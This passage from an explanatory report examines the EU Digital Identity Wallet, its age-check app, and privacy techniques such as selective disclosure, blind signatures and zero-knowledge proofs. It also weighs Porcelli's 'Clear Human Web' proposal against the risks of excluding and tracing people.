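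Governments were the most trusted issuers overall, followed by nonprofit organisations. Several participants made an exception for social media, where some found private companies acceptable. One didn't want a government credential there because it would add "another layer of surveillance". For AI chatbots, participants most often chose a phone number as the basis for a credential, followed by an iris scan.

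The study provides little evidence about the people most at risk of exclusion. Of the participants, 87% had a university degree, 65% had a background in technology, and all had already used services that required verification. An exile or an undocumented worker might not share their trust in governments.

Some of the participants' suggestions would also make exclusion worse. To stop people from sharing or selling credentials, they proposed regular biometric checks, which would be harder to pass for anyone with a poor camera or a changing face. One participant suggested blocking a credential when someone used it from an unfamiliar place or device. That would stop some thieves, but it could also block a refugee who had just crossed a border and bought a new phone.

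## The EU Digital Identity Wallet and checks that do not reveal the person

World had to build its register of people from nothing, but European governments already keep registers. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a free app that puts a person's official identity on their phone. The app can hold digital versions of an identity card, driving licence, disability certificate or education record. The European Commission tells future users that "you control what data is shared and who gets to use it." The wallet is a good test of how much exclusion cryptography can prevent, because the issuers already know most of the population and the law limits what services may demand.

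### Which countries have delivered

Every member state was supposed to have a wallet by 24 December 2026. By mid-September only three had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). These were probably Denmark, France and Italy, which had apps in public use but had not formally notified them to the EU. The Danish app, AltID, started with a proof of age and an identity card, and more than 230,000 people downloaded it in just under three weeks (B.T.'s *230.000 har hentet ny mobilapp til digital legitimation* (2026)).

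Romania had launched its ROWallet app by the start of September (Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, 2026), so it may have been one of the three that Euronews counted. Poland was preparing to launch in December (Jadhav's *Identt joins Poland’s mObywatel Europa EUDI Wallet sandbox*, 2026). Germany's wallet, d-you, will launch with around 40 partners on 2 January 2027, nine days after the deadline (Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026).

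On 2 December a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). That doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier count, since a government can release an app that doesn't yet do everything a full wallet must do. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had put a draft certification scheme out for public comment only in April. Even so, the wallet was the only one of 42 areas with "significant progress" in an official assessment published by the Council of the EU.

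Because of the delay, hardly anyone can yet lose access to a service for not having a wallet, but people who would rather not upload a passport are still waiting for that alternative.

### The age-check app

The Commission has also developed a smaller app that proves only that its user is old enough. In April 2026 it urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year, according to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026). Users set up the app with a government identity document or a similar credential, then receive a batch of digital statements, called attestations, to show to websites.

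In September the Commission proposed banning children under 13 from social media and allowing only parent-supervised accounts until 15. Platforms would rely on the app to enforce these rules, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *To Enforce Its Proposed Social Media Ban for 450 Million Pre-Teens* (2026).

The app's short security record is not reassuring. The Greek technology site Techmaniacs reported in August that a cybersecurity researcher claims to have bypassed the app twice. A bypass doesn't by itself expose anyone's documents, but it may lead the developers to add stricter checks. Kolas (2026) warns in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that hackers can attack the initial identity check, however private the later proofs are.

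Babenhauserheide (2026), in *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea*, criticises the specification for postponing the revocation feature that would let users cancel stolen attestations, and for stating that apps "should" rather than "shall" support zero-knowledge proofs. His conclusion that nobody will implement the proofs goes further than the evidence, because the specification names them as the preferred method, though a national app could still leave them out.

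### Why hiding your name doesn't hide you

Suppose Amina, the pseudonymous activist from the section on World ID, lives in an EU country and wants to join a forum for adults. Her wallet can use selective disclosure to prove her age without giving her name.

1. When the issuer creates her credential, it takes each fact about her, such as her name, her date of birth and "over 18", adds a different random number to each, and computes a hash of the result.
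2. The issuer signs the list of hashes.
3. At the forum, her wallet sends the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the random number that goes with it. The forum computes the hash, finds it on the list and checks the signature.

C2PA uses hashes in much the same way to allow redaction. The random numbers stop the forum from guessing the hidden facts. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, so without the random number a computer could hash them all and see which one matched.

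The forum doesn't learn Amina's name, but the signed list is the same every time she uses it. If she shows the same credential to an online wine shop that delivers to her home, the shop and the forum can compare signatures and work out who is behind her pseudonym.

The issuer can make this harder by giving her many copies of the credential, each with new random numbers, for her wallet to use once and discard. The EU age-check app can work this way. The shop and the forum then see nothing in common. But the issuer made all the copies, so if it keeps a record of them and the forum shares the copy it received, the two together can still identify her.

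Porcelli reports that the cryptographers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat point out that both of the wallet's main credential formats let an issuer and a website work together to trace someone. Burmeister, Lehmann and colleagues found that a malicious issuer can also trace people through the values it signs in a batch. Digital rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

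### How an issuer can sign something it hasn't seen

A blind signature prevents the issuer from recognising what it signed. David Chaum invented the method in the early 1980s for untraceable payments. It works with RSA, a common signature method.

The issuer publishes two numbers, n = 55 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 27, secret. All results are remainders after division by 55, written "mod 55". To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power 27. To check a signature, anyone can raise it to the power 3 and see whether the result is the original number.

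1. Amina's phone picks a random token, 7, and a random blinding factor, 3.
2. It cubes the blinding factor to get 27 and multiplies this by the token. 7 × 27 = 189, which is 24 mod 55. The phone sends 24 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that Amina is entitled to a token. It then computes 24²⁷ mod 55 and returns the answer, 29.
4. The phone removes the blinding. Multiplying by 37 undoes multiplication by 3, because 3 × 37 = 111, which is 1 mod 55. So it computes 29 × 37 = 1,073, which is 28 mod 55.
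5. Amina gives the forum the token, 7, and the signature, 28. The forum computes 28³ = 21,952, which is 7 mod 55, so the signature is valid.

This works because raising a number to the power 27 reverses cubing. The issuer raised the blinded token, 7 × 3³, to the power 27, which gave 7²⁷ × 3. The phone then removed the 3, leaving 7²⁷, an ordinary signature on 7.

The issuer saw 24 and 29, while the forum saw 7 and 28. Even if they compare records, the issuer can't tell that the token was Amina's, because blinding the token 2 with a factor of 23 also gives 24 (2 × 23³ mod 55 = 24). More computing power wouldn't help, since the issuer's records fit both tokens equally well.

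Real keys are hundreds of digits long. Real systems also hash the token before blinding it, because in this toy version anyone could start from 28, cube it and pretend that the issuer had signed 7. Since digital tokens are easy to copy, the forum has to refuse any token it has already accepted.

An issuer could still make Amina's tokens traceable by signing them with a key it uses for nobody else. Her phone can prevent this by accepting only a key that the issuer has published for everyone. Timing is harder to protect against. If she collects a token at 8.59 and joins the forum at 9.00, an issuer working with the forum could narrow down who she is, so her phone should collect tokens well before she needs them.

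### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

When Amina's blind tokens run out, she has to go back to the issuer for more. With zero-knowledge proofs, she can keep using the same credential without anyone being able to link the uses.

Longfellow, an open-source Google system designed by Frigo and shelat, does this for one of the credential formats that the EU wallet uses. The phone runs the same checks on the credential that a website would run, but doesn't show the website the calculation. Instead, it scrambles the steps with random numbers and answers random spot checks on them. Someone without a valid credential would have to fake part of the calculation, and the spot checks would almost certainly catch it. The random numbers keep the answers from revealing anything about the credential beyond what the holder chose to disclose.

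Longfellow can prove that the credential has a valid signature, belongs to this phone, and has not expired or been revoked. Porcelli reports that this takes less than a second on a phone and requires no change from the issuer. That is a big practical advantage because governments wouldn't have to replace the credentials they already issue.

The table shows who could link two of Amina's visits from the cryptography alone, ignoring her internet address, cookies and the timing of her visits.

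| Method | Two websites together | A website and the issuer together | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure with one credential | Yes | Yes | Built into the wallet's credential formats |
| Single-use copies | No | Yes | In the age-check specification |
| Blind tokens | No | No | Cloudflare and Apple use them, but not to prove personhood |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Specified for the wallet, but switched off in the EU's reference app |

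The EU publishes a reference wallet for governments to build on. Its core library includes Longfellow as an option, documented for in-person use, but the wallet app doesn't turn it on. The published version of Longfellow also has to reveal at least one fact, so it can't yet prove only that someone holds an official identity.

### What the law promises

Under Regulation 2024/1183, using the wallet is voluntary. Public and private services may not restrict or disadvantage people who don't use it, and people must still be able to identify themselves in other existing ways. Services may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. Porcelli notes that the wallet must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service that requests one.

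This is much better than China's network number, which also lets people hide their names from websites but not from the police. But alternatives to the wallet don't have to be equally private, so a person who avoids it might have to upload a passport instead. A government could also remove the right to a pseudonym by passing a law that requires identification. The Spanish prime minister's proposal to tie every social media account to a wallet would be a step toward such a law.

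The law also requires services to register before they ask a wallet for data, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. This makes it harder for anonymous data collectors to request people's details. But *Harbour News*, the invented outlet in exile, might not dare to register, and then it couldn't use the wallet to keep bots out of its comments. The age-check app avoids this problem, because websites that only check its attestations don't have to register.

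### The Clear Human Web

Lorenzo Porcelli, an independent researcher, has proposed a way to use the wallet to show any website that a visitor is a person without revealing anything else. Automated traffic made up more than half of web traffic in 2025, by one estimate he cites, and sites that block it often do so by internet address. People who use Tor to hide their location share addresses with many strangers, so they face the most tests to prove they are human. A token that proves a person is present could spare them those tests.

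In Porcelli's design, a person vouches for a limited number of visits.

1. Amina's browser contacts a token issuer, the only party that has to register. The issuer asks her wallet to prove that she holds an official identity, without asking for her name or any other attribute.
2. Her wallet also gives the issuer a pseudonym, which the issuer uses to count how many tokens she has received.
3. The issuer blind-signs a fixed number of tokens, k, which are valid until it changes its key. Porcelli calls this period an epoch.
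4. When she visits a participating site, her browser spends one token. The site checks the signature without contacting the issuer, and lets her read for the length of a session.
5. Publishers take part too. An issuer blind-signs the site's domain name, and readers' browsers show a badge that a person vouches for the site.

One person can appear to be as many visitors as the number of tokens they can get from all the issuers a site accepts. If a site accepts three issuers and each gives out 20 tokens per epoch, one person can open 60 sessions per epoch. If each session lasts an hour and the site allows ten pages a minute, that person's software could copy 36,000 pages. The limit would slow down a company that wants to copy the whole web, but 36,000 pages is still a lot for one reader.

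The limit doesn't hold yet because current wallet designs let a user delete a pseudonym and create another, which the issuer would treat as a new person with another 20 tokens. Porcelli acknowledges this and says wallets need a way to limit each person to one pseudonym per issuer. The EU's technical framework keeps this as a requirement, but the current design doesn't support it.

A dishonest site could also take the token Amina gave it and use it to enter another site. An issuer that stopped checking identities would let bots into every site that trusted it, until the maintainers of the issuer list removed it. Porcelli leaves open who those maintainers should be.

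His longer-term version, which no wallet supports yet, has no tokens or issuer. Amina would connect through Tor, and her phone would give each site a zero-knowledge proof and a pseudonym that works only on that site. The proof and pseudonym would work much like the personhood credential that Adler and colleagues propose.

Porcelli acknowledges that even the best version excludes people who have no official identity in a wallet, including residents of countries outside the EU, and anyone without a suitable personal device. He also accepts that the state could stop a person's supply of tokens by revoking her identity credential.

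### Enrolment, false rejection and cost

These tools do least about the first of the five ways to be excluded, being unable to enrol. For a member of the *Harbour News* team who is waiting for an asylum decision, enrolment would depend on whether the host country accepted her temporary papers.

The wallet could reduce false rejections, because a person who has enrolled doesn't have to photograph her documents for every new website. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 10% of people, roughly the rate of the best product in the American test described earlier, and someone needs to pass at five websites. If the errors are independent, separate checks leave a 41% chance that at least one site will refuse her, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five will. With a single wallet enrolment, the chance of being refused is 10%, but a refusal shuts her out of all five sites. A fallback is therefore more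 important with the wallet, even though fewer people may need it.

The wallet also adds a new kind of false rejection. According to a user's complaint on GitHub, *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, the age-check app's documentation listed device checks by Google and Apple. These checks are meant to confirm that the app is genuine and that the phone hasn't been tampered with. But they can reject a phone whose owner has replaced its standard software with a more secure system, as a journalist or dissident might do. That person couldn't prove her age with the app, even with valid papers and a working phone.

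Dropping the device checks would let more people use the wallet, but it would also make it easier to copy credentials or fake the app. A government could instead accept other secure hardware, such as a chip on an identity card, so that Google and Apple wouldn't decide which devices qualify.

The wallet is free, but using it requires a smartphone, which costs money. The paper QR codes that Eichholtzer recommends would help people without smartphones. They are the cheapest fallback but also the least private, because paper can't compute a blind signature or a zero-knowledge proof. A printed code is the same every time, so two services that scan it can link its holder's visits.

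### Records, small groups and revocation

Blind tokens and zero-knowledge proofs help most the people who are afraid to leave a record. A forum that uses either has no passport copy to leak and no name to hand over in response to a subpoena. But the forum still sees the visitor's internet address unless the visitor uses Tor. The first token issuer in Porcelli's design also sees that a particular identity credential has collected tokens. If the government runs the issuer or obtains its records, it can find out who has tokens and how often they collect more, though not which sites they visit.

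The group a person hides in can also be small. A blind token shows which issuer signed it, so it reveals the holder's country if each country has its own issuer. On a forum with only one regular member from Malta, every Maltese token is probably hers. The same problem is likely in the first weeks of any new system, when few people have enrolled.

Revocation is necessary because people lose phones and criminals obtain credentials by fraud. Websites can check for revoked credentials with little loss of privacy if they download a list of them, like the one proposed for C2PA certificates. Another option is to make credentials expire quickly. The age-check app's attestations last three months, according to Babenhauserheide, so a thief might be able to use them for that long.

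The greater danger for a dissident is that the government revokes a genuine credential. In the Clear Human Web, tokens she already has keep working until the epoch ends. If an epoch lasts 30 days and the state revokes her credential on day 10, she has up to 20 days left. A longer epoch would give more time to her, but also to anyone who had stolen or rented tokens. A zero-knowledge proof could cut her off sooner, because it has to show that the credential is still valid. Cryptography can keep the government from seeing what she reads, but if her credential is revoked, only a court or another independent body can make the government restore it.

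### When easy checks lead to more of them

None of these methods helps people who are distrusted because they have no credential, and wide adoption could make their position worse. Most websites don't ask visitors for identity documents, partly because many visitors would leave. Suppose a document check would drive away 400 of a site's 1,000 daily visitors, but a tap on a wallet would drive away only 30, mostly people who don't have one. The owner might reject the document check but adopt the wallet check. If 200 sites made the same choice, people without a wallet would be shut out of all 200.

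The EU aims for 80% of citizens to use a digital ID by 2030, and very large online platforms must accept the wallet from late December 2027 from users who ask to log in with it, according to *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, an online reference article. This rule does not oblige users to have a wallet. But if Europe adopts the proposed social media rules, adults will also have to show that they are old enough, as they already do on pornography sites in Britain. Babenhauserheide says the age-check specification also mentions age-based discounts as a future use.

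The Clear Human Web would go further by requiring proof to read an ordinary public page. Its badge for publishers would add to the pressure, because people could become as suspicious of sites without one as they are of unsigned pictures.

Private checks are still an improvement where a site would otherwise collect passports or block everyone on Tor. The risk comes from adding checks to sites that now have none. The regulation's rule against disadvantaging people without a wallet could limit that risk if regulators enforce it. The registration requirement also gives regulators some idea of which services ask for wallet data. Porcelli's sites would not have to register, which would spare small publishers the paperwork but make it harder for regulators to see how many sites had started to demand proof.
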